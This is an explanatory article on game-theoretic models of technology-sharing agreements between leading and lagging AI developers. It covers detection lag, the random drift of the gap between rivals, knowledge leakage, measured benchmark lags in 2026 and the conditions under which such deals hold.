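# Technology-sharing agreements between AI developers when progress is uncertain and reneging is hard to detect

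## What a technology-sharing agreement is and what can go wrong with it

In a technology-sharing agreement between AI developers, the developer that is ahead (the leader) shares some of its technical discoveries, and in return the developer that is behind (the laggard) stops its own research towards the most powerful and dangerous systems. The developers may be firms or states. AI governance researchers have proposed such agreements to reduce the pressure to race, where each side hurries for fear of the other. They study these agreements mainly with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no such agreement.

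Suppose one developer has made twenty discoveries and its rival has made seventeen, all of which the leader has too. The gap, meaning the number of discoveries the leader has and the laggard lacks, is three. Both are trying to reach transformative AI (TAI), which here means the breakthrough that ends the race and rewards whoever reaches it first. Neither knows how many more discoveries that will take. The leader offers to share one of its older discoveries each time it makes a new one, if the laggard shuts down its own programme. When the leader makes its twenty-first discovery, the laggard receives its eighteenth, so the gap stays at three.

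Stafford and Trager modelled this trade mathematically in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). They leave open how to measure real technology, which doesn't come in countable units, but suggest that an agreement could require the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date or to disclose named milestones on a schedule. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that a leading state could instead share computing power, data, access to finished systems or a portion of the profits, and that it could tie access to compliance with safety rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a more specific deal in which the United States would give rival states narrow AI models that favour defence over attack. In return, the rivals would credibly commit to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal the weights (the learned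 numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced American systems.

### What each side gains

The laggard gets technology without paying for the research, and in Stafford and Trager's model it advances at the same average pace as it would have on its own. The leader no longer has a rival that could overtake it, so it can think longer before it deploys something risky. Both sides also face fewer accidents, because only the leader is trying out new systems for the first time, and the laggard receives designs that the leader has already tested. The agreement also eliminates duplicated work, since the laggard no longer has to repeat discoveries the leader has already made.

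In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, research costs a developer 1 per period, and each developer's research causes accidents with an expected loss of 0.25 to each side. A laggard that stops therefore saves itself 1.25 per period and saves the leader 0.25, but it gives up its chance of reaching TAI first.

Some of these gains are less certain than they appear. The model assumes that knowledge the leader shares carries no accident risk for the laggard, whereas Dennis and colleagues count the spread of dangerous capabilities among the main hazards of sharing. The laggard may also already get much of its technology without an agreement. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a pause between two AI powers, a laggard six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, meaning technology that reaches it from outside without an agreement. If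 that figure is roughly right, the leader has to offer something the laggard would not get anyway.

A leader that feels safe may also see nothing to gain from an agreement. After a summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said the American lead was at least a year and perhaps as much as two. The Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This position is coherent, because the leader's main reason to share is that the laggard might otherwise win or cause accidents while trying. A leader that thinks both unlikely will keep its technology to itself.

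### How a deal can last without a court

Whether such a deal would hold depends on the developers' incentives, which a toy example can illustrate. In each period, two developers each choose whether to keep the deal or break it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both break it, they are back in the race and get 1 each. If only one breaks it, the breaker gets 5 and the other gets 0.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If our two developers meet only once, the only equilibrium is that both break the deal, because each does better by breaking it whether the other keeps it (5 against 3) or breaks it (1 against 0). They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the deal.

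Repeated play changes this, because a developer that cheats this year faces the same rival next year. How much next year matters depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. Stafford and Trager use δ = 0.95 in their worked cases. At that value, a payoff of 1 next period is worth 0.95 today, and a payoff of 1 in every period, starting with this one, is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

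Suppose both sides follow a grim trigger, the rule that one breach ends cooperation for good. Keeping the deal forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it gives 5 once and then 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.95, keeping the deal is worth 60 and breaking it 24. An impatient player with δ = 0.3 breaks the deal, because keeping it is worth about 4.3 and breaking it about 5.4. The two are equal at δ = 0.5. Above that value the deal is self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it without outside enforcement because it expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

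The calculation assumes that a breach is discovered immediately. The delay before the other side learns of a breach, called the detection lag, makes cheating more profitable. If the breach stays hidden for one more period, the cheat collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the deal rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a much richer model in which two AI firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. The longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to stop cooperating.

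Rivals may not reach a deal even if it is an equilibrium. Permanent racing is also an equilibrium of the toy game, because if you are sure the other side will break the deal, you should break it yourself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and restraint are likewise both equilibria over a middle range of risk. So two rivals could know that an agreement would hold once they had it, yet keep racing because they have no reason to trust the first step. The toy game also assumes that payoffs are the same in every period. In a technology race, knowledge accumulates and the gap between rivals changes, so a deal that is self-enforcing this year may not stay that way.

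### Reneging and bad luck

Reneging means breaking the deal on purpose. The leader reneges by hiding a discovery that obliges it to share something. Each time it does this, the gap widens while the laggard does no research, and eventually the laggard's threat to resume racing no longer deters the leader. The laggard reneges by doing research in secret while still accepting deliveries. Stafford and Trager point out that this is attractive because the laggard may reach TAI first if the secret work goes well, and the deliveries still keep it from falling further behind if the work goes badly. However, the laggard has to pay for the research, it can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it.

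A leader can also fail to deliver without reneging, because research is uncertain and a laboratory can work hard for a year without discovering anything. A missed delivery is any date on which the leader owed a discovery and handed over none, whatever the reason. An innocent miss is a missed delivery by a leader that had nothing new to share.

In game-theoretic terms, the laggard faces both hidden action and hidden luck. A hidden action is a choice the other side cannot see, such as putting a research team in an unmarked data centre. Hidden luck is an outcome that nobody chose and only one side can see, such as a hundred failed experiments. Either is manageable alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, a firm's capability is the sum of the speeds it has chosen in the past. Research involves no luck, so a rival can work out the firm's conduct from its capability figures once they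 are disclosed. But when discoveries arrive at random, a laggard that cannot see the leader's discoveries has no way to know whether the leader is, as Stafford and Trager put it, "reneging or has simply been unlucky".

Some invented numbers show how bad this can be. Suppose the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery each quarter and owes the laggard one discovery a year. Suppose also that, after a run of poor years, it starts this year with nothing the laggard lacks. The chance that an honest leader finds nothing in four quarters is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If the laggard had thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of the leader being a cheat that would withhold whatever it found, it should raise that to about 46% when the year ends without a delivery. A laggard that applies the grim trigger here will therefore end a good agreement with an honest partner slightly more often than not. But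 if it overlooks the miss, and the leader expects it to, then the leader loses nothing by withholding and the agreement no longer has the threat that held it together.

The leader also cannot easily show that it has kept the agreement. To prove that it found nothing, it would have to open its laboratories and reveal everything in them that it never agreed to share.

The laggard has no exact counterpart to the leader's innocent failure to deliver, because its duty is to refrain from research, and bad luck can't cause it to do research. Misunderstandings are still possible. Stafford and Trager allow that a real agreement might let the laggard keep working in neighbouring fields as long as this did not bring it too close to TAI, and such work could look suspicious even when it was permitted. The parties can partly prevent these disputes by defining in advance which work is allowed, but careful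 drafting helps much less when a delivery fails to arrive for reasons only the leader knows.

### Firms and states

Everything so far applies to any two developers, but it also matters who they are. Two firms under the same legal system can sign a licence with delivery dates, a right to inspect the books and damages for breach. If the licensor then claims to have invented nothing, a court can order it to produce its records. Firms may not need a safety motive to share technology. Chen and Zeng (2026), in *Voluntary Technology Sharing to Rivals*, use a model of two competing firms to show that one can profit from handing its technology to the other, because a rival with two products has reason not to undercut itself, and this can soften price competition. But a promise between competitors to give up a line of research may break competition law, and then no court will enforce it.

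Rival states mostly have no court with authority over them. Stafford and Trager therefore model the players as states. They count private firms' research as part of a state's knowledge when export controls or informal pressure give that state better access to it than its rival has. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms that act without government intervention, though they think their results might also apply to the competition between the United States and China.

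The lack of a court to enforce these agreements shows in how officials talk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quoted him while urging talks with China on this issue. Bessent's reasoning is correct if the two countries play the game only once, but incomplete if they play it repeatedly, because whether China holds back may then depend on whether the United States does. A self-enforcing deal is meant to make each side's restraint depend on the other's.

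So far, the two governments have agreed only to much less demanding steps. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. In November Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, though neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither step involves handing over technology or closing a research programme, so neither tests whether the leader is honest about its discoveries.

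### The model behind the idea

Stafford and Trager named their paper after the International Atomic Energy Agency because they see the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an earlier trade of the same sort. Their contribution was to combine several features of a technology race in one model. Many earlier models, including a well-known one of AI development by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, were static, meaning that each player chooses only once and so can't punish the others. Other scholars used repeated games, which allow punishment, but in which no stock of arms or knowledge carries over between periods. James Fearon's arms-race model lets stocks grow, but its players respond only to current stocks and not to the other side's past behavior, which again rules out punishment.

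Stafford and Trager model a race in which progress is random, each side's knowledge accumulates, both sides make choices in every period, and accidents hurt everyone. They knew of no model in any discipline that had combined these four features, and they added the option to share some of one's findings as a fifth. Randomness affects the race as well as the sharing agreement, because a laggard always has some chance of overtaking a leader that works just as hard. Stafford and Trager find that an agreement can hold under some conditions, including some in which one side cannot observe the other's research at all.

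The sharing model comes from *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper. The copy on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, is still labelled "preliminary", as it was in July 2022, and no later version seems to exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing advanced AI, still cited the 2022 version. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a separate model of when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safer. The sharing model's findings for hidden research and hidden discoveries come from numerical computation over chosen parameter values, so they show that a deal can hold in such cases, but not how common those cases are in the world.

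## How random discoveries change the gap between two developers

Suppose two developers race without a deal. In Stafford and Trager's model, each makes a discovery with probability v in each period of research, and never more than one. One side's luck has no effect on the other's. If the leader shares nothing, the gap can change in three ways in a period:

- It grows by one if the leader makes a discovery and the laggard doesn't. The probability is v(1 − v).
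- It shrinks by one if the laggard makes a discovery and the leader doesn't. The probability is again v(1 − v).
- It stays the same if both make a discovery or neither does. The probability is v² + (1 − v)².

In one of Stafford and Trager's worked cases, v = 0.4, so the gap has a 24% chance of growing, a 24% chance of shrinking and a 52% chance of staying the same.

Mathematicians call this kind of movement a random walk. Steps up and down are equally likely, so the gap doesn't change on average, but the range of likely gaps widens with time. The variance, the average squared distance from the expected gap, is 2v(1 − v)n after n periods, as long as the race lasts. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of the drift. With v = 0.4, this is about 1.4 discoveries after four periods and 3.5 after twenty-five. So a lead of three is fairly safe in the short run, but over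 twenty-five periods ordinary luck could erase or double it.

The drift is fastest when v is one half. If both developers find something in nearly every period, or in almost none, the gap barely moves.

### The laggard's chance of drawing level

Stafford and Trager assume that each frontier discovery, meaning one neither side has made before, has the same chance t of being TAI and ending the race. In the same worked case, t = 0.1, so TAI takes ten more frontier discoveries on average. A leader that stays ahead throughout needs about 25 periods to make them. The laggard's discoveries can't be TAI while it is behind, because the leader has already made them.

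The following calculation gives the probability that the laggard catches up with the leader before the race ends. It uses Stafford and Trager's rules but does not appear in their paper.

Let p be the chance that a laggard one discovery behind draws level before TAI. In the next period, one of four things happens:

- The laggard draws level, with probability b = v(1 − v).
- The leader moves two ahead without reaching TAI, with probability a = v(1 − v)(1 − t).
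- The leader reaches TAI, with probability vt, and the race is over.
- The gap is still one, and the laggard is back where it started.

A laggard that is two behind must first close one discovery and then another. The odds are the same each time, because the rules don't depend on how long the race has already lasted. Its chance is therefore p × p. Putting the four cases together gives

p = b + ap² + (1 − a − b − vt)p,

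which rearranges to

ap² − (a + b + vt)p + b = 0.

The larger solution of this equation is always above 1, so p is the smaller one. The chance of closing a gap of g is p to the power g.

With v = 0.4 and t = 0.1, a is 0.216, b is 0.24 and vt is 0.04, which makes p about 0.69. The laggard's chance of catching up is 69% from a gap of one, 48% from two, 33% from three and under 3% from ten.

Two developers that are level have identical prospects, so the laggard wins half of the races in which it catches up. It reaches TAI first about 17% of the time from a gap of three, and about 1% of the time from a gap of ten.

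If two equally productive developers were in a race that never ended (t = 0), p would be 1, and the laggard would be certain to draw level eventually from any gap. The leader's only protection is that the race may end first. The table shows how much the laggard's chance of drawing level depends on t and on the two discovery rates. The leader's rate is 0.4 in every column, and t is 0.1 in all but the last.

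| Gap | Laggard's rate 0.4 | Laggard's rate 0.3 | Laggard's rate 0.5 | Laggard's rate 0.4, t = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 53% | 80% | 84% |
| 2 | 48% | 28% | 63% | 71% |
| 3 | 33% | 15% | 51% | 59% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.2% | 10% | 18% |

A laggard that is three discoveries behind and three-quarters as productive as the leader is less than half as likely to catch up as an equally productive one. Differences in productivity matter more as the race goes on. A leader that makes 0.4 discoveries per period gains, on average, one discovery every ten periods on a laggard that makes 0.3. This advantage grows in proportion to time, while the spread due to luck grows only with the square root of time.

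The calculation also assumes that discovery rates never change. If AI systems help with AI research, each discovery makes the next one come sooner, and a lucky run gives the leader a lasting advantage in speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* models this effect without randomness. Its capability scale runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. A leader at full speed covers the whole scale in 18 months, but takes only about three of those months to cover the second half of the scale.

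A laggard can stay the same number of months behind the leader while falling much further behind in capability. Under the model's parameters, a laggard that starts six months behind trails by about 6% of the capability scale. If it is still six months behind when the leader reaches the top, it has covered only 29% of the scale and trails by 71%.

### Giving up and leapfrogging

So far the laggard has kept researching however far behind it fell. Stafford and Trager find that this can be rational if ordinary discoveries are worth enough. In their example, each discovery yields a total benefit of 0.9 per period, split equally once both sides have it. A laggard with no hope of reaching TAI first still gets 0.45 per period from each discovery it makes, starting in the next period. At a discount factor of 0.95, that is worth 8.55 today. With a 40% chance of a discovery, a period of research is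 worth about 3.4 to the laggard, more than the 1.25 it would save by stopping. If ordinary discoveries yielded less than about 0.33 per period in total, a laggard that fell far enough behind would stop for good.

The possibility that the laggard will give up matters most when it is close to doing so. If it gives up once the gap reaches four, its chance of drawing level when the gap is three is 20%, compared with 33% if it never gives up. The chance falls only from 69% to 66% when the gap is one.

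Economists have studied the same decision in patent races, where the first firm to invent something takes the whole prize. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) found that even a tiny head start can make a rival drop out. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the invention rises with the time it has spent on research, and both firms would expect to lose money if both stayed in until the end. The later starter could still win by luck, but the earlier starter will always have more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against an active rival. Both firms can foresee this, so the later starter drops out immediately.

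The result changes if the laggard can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show this by splitting the research into two stages. A laggard that gets lucky in the first stage can enter the second while its more experienced rival is still in the first, and the rival may then drop out. The chance of this can be enough to keep the laggard in the race. Stafford and Trager's race has many stages, so leapfrogging is always possible. Their laggard also earns something from each discovery along the way, unlike the loser of a patent race.

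Secrecy, like luck, can keep a laggard in the race. In another of the 1983 models, progress is certain, but each firm learns what its rival did only one period later. Each firm can advance zero, one or two steps in a period, and advancing two costs more than twice as much as advancing one. A laggard one step behind sometimes advances two steps, hoping to catch up before the leader can respond, but a laggard further behind drops out. As the delay shrinks towards zero, any laggard drops out, however small the gap. So hidden research, which makes an agreement harder to enforce, also gives a laggard a reason to keep racing when there is no agreement.

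Later work looked at how hard each side tries. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the laggard and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same in a two-stage race, and also considered licences under which the leader shares its interim results. If effort responds to the gap in this way, the random walk is no longer symmetric, because the side that is ahead also tends to be faster and its lead tends to grow.

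Laboratory experiments support only part of this. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people competed in pairs in 470 races to accumulate 16 points of knowledge. In each round a player could buy zero, one or two points, and if both players bought any, each received an extra one. In theory, a player who starts two or more points behind should give up immediately. But players who were behind still bought between 0.8 and 1.0 points per round on average, compared with about 1.5 for those ahead and 1.7 for those who were level. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. However, players always received the points they bought, so those who were behind couldn't catch up through luck.

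Zizzo's (2002) experiment, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers' model itself. Leaders didn't invest more than laggards who were moderately behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. In both experiments, people gave up less readily than the theory predicts. Students playing for small sums are very different from governments, but if governments are similarly stubborn, a leader can't count on its rival dropping out.

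A laggard can also take more risks instead of doing more research. In Stafford and colleagues' model of risky deployment, a very hostile but still capable laggard cuts corners because waiting would probably mean losing. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. A laggard that is far behind has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, so it is less dangerous.

### Knowledge that leaks to the laggard

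In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader's knowledge reaches the laggard only if the leader hands it over. In practice it also leaks, for example when researchers publish papers or change jobs. Stafford and Trager note that states can slow leakage with export controls and limits on academic collaboration, but they don't model it. *Agreements Have a Clock* models leakage but leaves out random discoveries.

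Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G, which is now an amount of capability and no longer a count of discoveries. The laggard's own research closes an amount r each month, and leakage closes a share d of whatever gap remains. At first the gap shrinks at a rate of r + dG. As the laggard gets closer there is less left to copy, so leakage fades, and at the very end the laggard depends entirely on its own research. If r and d stay constant, the laggard catches up after

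ln(1 + u)/d months, where u = dG/r.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of leaked progress to own progress at the moment the leader halts.

Suppose a laggard has been keeping pace six months behind the leader, with u = 3.9 and d = 0.132. Leakage initially supplies about 80% of its progress. If the leader halts, the laggard needs ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months, to catch up, compared with six if it could maintain its initial speed. The more a laggard depends on copying, the longer the leader can pause before being caught, which may reassure a leader that relies heavily on secrecy.

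The paper's main calibration also lets the laggard's research accelerate. In this version, leakage closes 10.6% of the gap per month, and catching up still takes 12 months. The paper fits these numbers to a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, which are judgements rather than measurements and come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The result is sensitive to the assumed lead. In the constant-speed version, with the catch-up time held at 12 months, leakage supplies 94% of the laggard's initial progress if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight months.

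A leader that slows down without halting may never lose its lead. If it advances at a constant speed s, the gap moves towards (s − r)/d, where the leader's progress balances the laggard's research and the leakage. That gap is positive whenever the leader advances faster than the laggard's own research, so leakage alone can't put the laggard ahead. In the calibration, the laggard's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when the two have the same capability. The leader can therefore cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50% to just under 1% and stay ahead. At 0.5%, the laggard overtakes it after about 20 months.

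Adding leakage to the random walk would change the odds most for distant laggards. If a tenth of the gap leaks each period, a laggard ten discoveries behind gains one per period from leakage, compared with 0.4 from its own research at v = 0.4. Its chance of drawing level must be well above the 3% in the table. A laggard only one discovery behind gains just 0.1 per period from leakage, so it still has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research and luck.

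Developers also choose to release some of their knowledge. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer cares about its lead over its best rival. Opening an AI model brings in improvements from outsiders but also helps competitors. If everyone else keeps their AI models closed, a developer gains by opening its own only if the outside help is worth more than the boost to its best rival. This is more likely for developers that are far behind, since the leaders have little to learn from them. The paper's race has only one round of choices, so it can't show how such releases would change the gap over time. But it suggests that voluntary releases mostly spread knowledge from developers that are behind, and that the leaders' knowledge spreads largely against their will.

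### Gaps measured in 2026

The lead has often switched between top laboratories. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests of AI systems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the top score in August 2025 (150.0). Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November (153.5), and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 retook the lead in December (153.7). Google led again in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6), and OpenAI regained the lead in March with GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7).

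These four changes in seven months look like a random walk near zero, but the scores are too imprecise to confirm every change. The uncertainty ranges for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both run from about 151 to 161, so the 0.3-point difference between them is weak evidence that either model was ahead. It is safer to say the two companies were close to level throughout.

The gap is clearer between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If it required the open model to score higher, the 2026 lag would be six months.

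This lag also roughly indicates how far China is behind the United States. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, slightly more than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. A lag of four to six months is much shorter than the American lead of one to two years that President Trump claimed in September.

Other tests give different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then was well ahead of both, scoring 60 against 51. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September lag of about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and an October lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*,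 an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests.

The lag can also change abruptly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the arrival of two closed models in April 2026 as among the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. Even so, AISI found that open models had moved closer to closed ones in cyber capability. It estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

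None of these figures measures the gap as Stafford and Trager define it. Their model covers a single field where each discovery builds on the last, so the leader knows everything the laggard knows. But two real laboratories with the same score may each know things the other doesn't, so either could have something to offer in a trade.

Scores reflect computing power as well as knowledge. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower. Moonshot may by then have had better methods than OpenAI had used for GPT-5, or it may have tuned its model to the tests, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

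Benchmarks also can't measure models that a laboratory keeps to itself. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable systems, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. This is the most serious limitation for a sharing agreement, because unreleased discoveries are the ones a leader could withhold.

The measured lags are more useful as evidence of how gaps change over time. If only luck affected the gap between open and closed models, it should have widened over the years. Yet Epoch AI's average lag for the first five months of 2026 differs by only a month from its average over almost three years. Leakage that grows with the gap would produce this stability, but so would lagging developers working harder when they fall behind. The gap may also have varied a lot in ways that two averages don't show.

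## The bargain when both sides can see each other's progress

Whether two developers can make a deal depends partly on how far one is ahead of the other. In Stafford and Trager's baseline model, each side sees the other's research, discoveries and accidents, so neither can cheat in secret. The deal then lasts if each side prefers keeping it to racing openly.

Each period of the game has four steps:

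1. Both developers decide whether to do research.
2. Both see who made a discovery and who caused an accident. A developer can do both in the same period.
3. Both see whether anyone has reached TAI. If someone has, the race is over.
4. The developer that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to give the other: all of it, some of it or none.

The main worked example uses the same values as the earlier sections: a discount factor of 0.95, a 40% chance of a discovery per period of research, a 10% chance that a frontier discovery is TAI, research costs of 1 and expected accident costs of 0.25 to each side. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period forever to a developer that has it alone, or 0.45 per period to each developer if both have it. The developer that reaches TAI first gets 1 in every later period, and the other loses 4.

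When the leader shares a discovery, it loses 0.45 per period and the laggard gains 0.45, so sharing alone creates no joint value. The joint gain from a deal comes from the laggard stopping, which saves the two sides a combined 1.5 per period. The loser of the TAI race also loses more than the winner gains, so both sides race mainly to avoid losing.

Under the deal, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, unless the new one is TAI. If the leader fails to share a discovery when required, or if the laggard does any research, the grim trigger applies and both sides race from then on.

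### When a distant laggard stays out

A laggard with no hope of winning has little reason to compete, so a large enough lead can prevent a race. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect and prove that it holds only if the payoff from ordinary discoveries is below some threshold.

The threshold depends on what each side would do if the laggard were too far behind to win. The following calculation uses the model's rules but is not in the paper.

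A hopeless laggard keeps researching only if a discovery is worth more than about 0.33 per period. Below that value, the laggard drops out, so the leader doesn't need a deal.

Above that, the leader has to decide whether stopping the laggard's research is worth the price. If it withholds one discovery and starts a race, it keeps half the payoff of that discovery for as long as the race lasts. Its lead doesn't grow any further on average, because the laggard's own research replaces the deliveries. But the leader also suffers from the laggard's accidents. So it prefers to share if

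B/2 ≤ F,

where B is the payoff from a discovery per period and F is the expected cost to the leader of the laggard's accidents per period. With F = 0.25, the leader shares with a hopeless laggard only if B is at most 0.5.

This gives three possible outcomes when the gap is very large. If the payoff from a discovery is below 0.33, the laggard stays out even without a deal. Between 0.33 and 0.5, the leader shares technology to keep the laggard out. Above 0.5, both sides race until one reaches TAI. The worked example has a payoff of 0.9, so even a very large lead does not prevent a race in that case.

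Accidents matter in Stafford and Trager's model because a laggard that stops eliminates half of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, models two players deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence and finds that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on a player's decision, because waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely. A leader that cannot lose therefore has a reason to share only if it believes its rival's restraint would make the world noticeably safer.

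### When the gap must be neither too small nor too large

If ordinary discoveries are too rewarding for the Hopeless Laggard effect to occur, a deal may still be possible at a moderate gap, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The leader shares only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, and the laggard accepts only if it is far enough behind that racing looks unattractive.

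The table shows this for the worked example. Its values follow from the model's rules and reproduce the pattern that Stafford and Trager report. They are present values and exclude income from knowledge each side already has, which is the same either way. The leader's values are for the moment just after it makes a discovery that isn't TAI, when it has to decide whether to share.

| Gap | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Laggard stays out | Laggard races |
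|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.9 | 40.8 | −2.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 43.9 | 43.1 | −2.4 | −4.7 |
| 3 | 43.9 | 44.4 | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| 4 | 43.9 | 45.1 | −2.4 | −10.2 |

Both sides prefer the deal only when the gap is two. The laggard prefers to race when the gap is one, and the leader prefers to withhold when it is three or more.

If the laggard stays out, it expects to lose 0.25 each period to the leader's accidents. It also has a 36% chance each period of receiving a discovery worth 8.55, and a 4% chance of seeing the leader reach TAI, after which the laggard loses 4 per period forever, or 76 in present value. These add up to −0.21 per period. Since the game continues with probability 0.96, the laggard's total value from staying out is −0.21/(1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about −2.4. Racing from two behind is worse, because the laggard would win only about 24% of the time, compared with 35% from one behind.

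A leader that withholds a discovery gains 8.55 immediately, because it keeps the whole payoff instead of half. But it then has to race from that point on, and in present value it loses 11.7 by switching from the deal to a race if the gap was one, 9.4 if it was two and 8.1 if it was three. The loss shrinks as the gap grows because a leader that is further ahead is less likely to lose the race. The loss exceeds the 8.55 gain at gaps of one and two but not at three, so the leader breaks the deal at three.

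If losing the race to TAI means a loss of only 1 per period, with everything else unchanged, the laggard becomes easy to satisfy. Even at a gap of one, it gets 23.5 from staying out and 21.0 from racing. But the leader now has little to fear from a race, because at a gap of one a race would reduce its payoff by 7.4 in present value, less than the 8.55 it gains by withholding. It would also withhold at any larger gap, so no deal is possible.

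Two rivals find it easier to cooperate when losing is worse for them, because the leader is then willing to share at larger gaps, and at a large enough gap the laggard is willing to stay out. The next table applies the same calculation to other levels of harm from losing.

| Cost of losing, per period | Gaps at which the leader shares | Gaps at which the laggard stays out | Gaps at which a deal holds |
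|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 or more | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 or more | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2 or more | none |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | 2 or more | 2 |
| 5.5 | 1 to 3 | 2 or more | 2 to 3 |
| 8 | 1 to 3 | 3 or more | 3 |
| 10 | 1 to 4 | 3 or more | 3 to 4 |

As the loss from defeat grows, deals become possible at larger gaps in progress, but an existing deal can also break. At a gap of two, the laggard stays out of the race if that loss is 5.5 but races if it is 8.

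High stakes alone are also not enough to produce the Goldilocks effect. Stafford and Trager's conditions for the effect include frequent discoveries, a basic payoff in a middle range and a low chance that any one discovery is TAI. They derived the conditions partly by numerical computation.

These results make timing important. A deal would hold the gap at two, but until the developers sign one, the gap has a 48% chance of changing in each period. If they negotiate for even one more period, they may lose the chance to make the deal.

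A leader that is slightly too far ahead for the deal to work can sometimes solve this by giving away a discovery. If the gap is three, it can hand over one discovery immediately and then keep the deal going at a gap of two. This is worthwhile because the leader faces the same choice each time it makes a discovery at a gap of two. At a gap of four, it would have to give away two discoveries, which would be worse for it than racing.

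Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, describes a similar "Goldilocks zone" in nuclear diplomacy. A state can best demand concessions for not building a bomb when it first becomes able to produce fissile material. Before that, its threat is weak, and after that, it has growing difficulty convincing others that it will stop. Volpe's upper limit comes from doubts about the state's promises. Nobody has such doubts in the baseline model, because the leader would see any research immediately. A laggard that is too close refuses the deal because it would rather race.

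### Paying the laggard in money

The leader could offer money instead of technology. A single large payment doesn't work, because the laggard can take the money and then race. Regular payments give the laggard a reason to stay out of the race, but the leader's advantage grows because it keeps making discoveries without sharing them.

This growth can prevent a deal. Suppose that a discovery yields only 0.3 per period, so a laggard that falls far enough behind will give up. Once the gap reaches that point, the leader can stop paying without causing a race. The laggard can foresee this, so it would rather start racing just before the gap gets that large. The leader can foresee that too, so it stops paying one step earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the two sides never agree to a deal. A technology-sharing deal avoids this because the laggard's threat to resume racing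 stays equally strong over time.

Stafford and Trager find that when discoveries are frequent but TAI is probably a long way off, the leader can secure a deal by sharing technology but not by paying the laggard. If discoveries are rare, payments may still work. A leader with a 40% chance of a discovery per period takes 2.5 periods on average to cover the last step before it can stop paying. With a 2% chance, it takes 50 periods, and a laggard may be content with payments that last that long.

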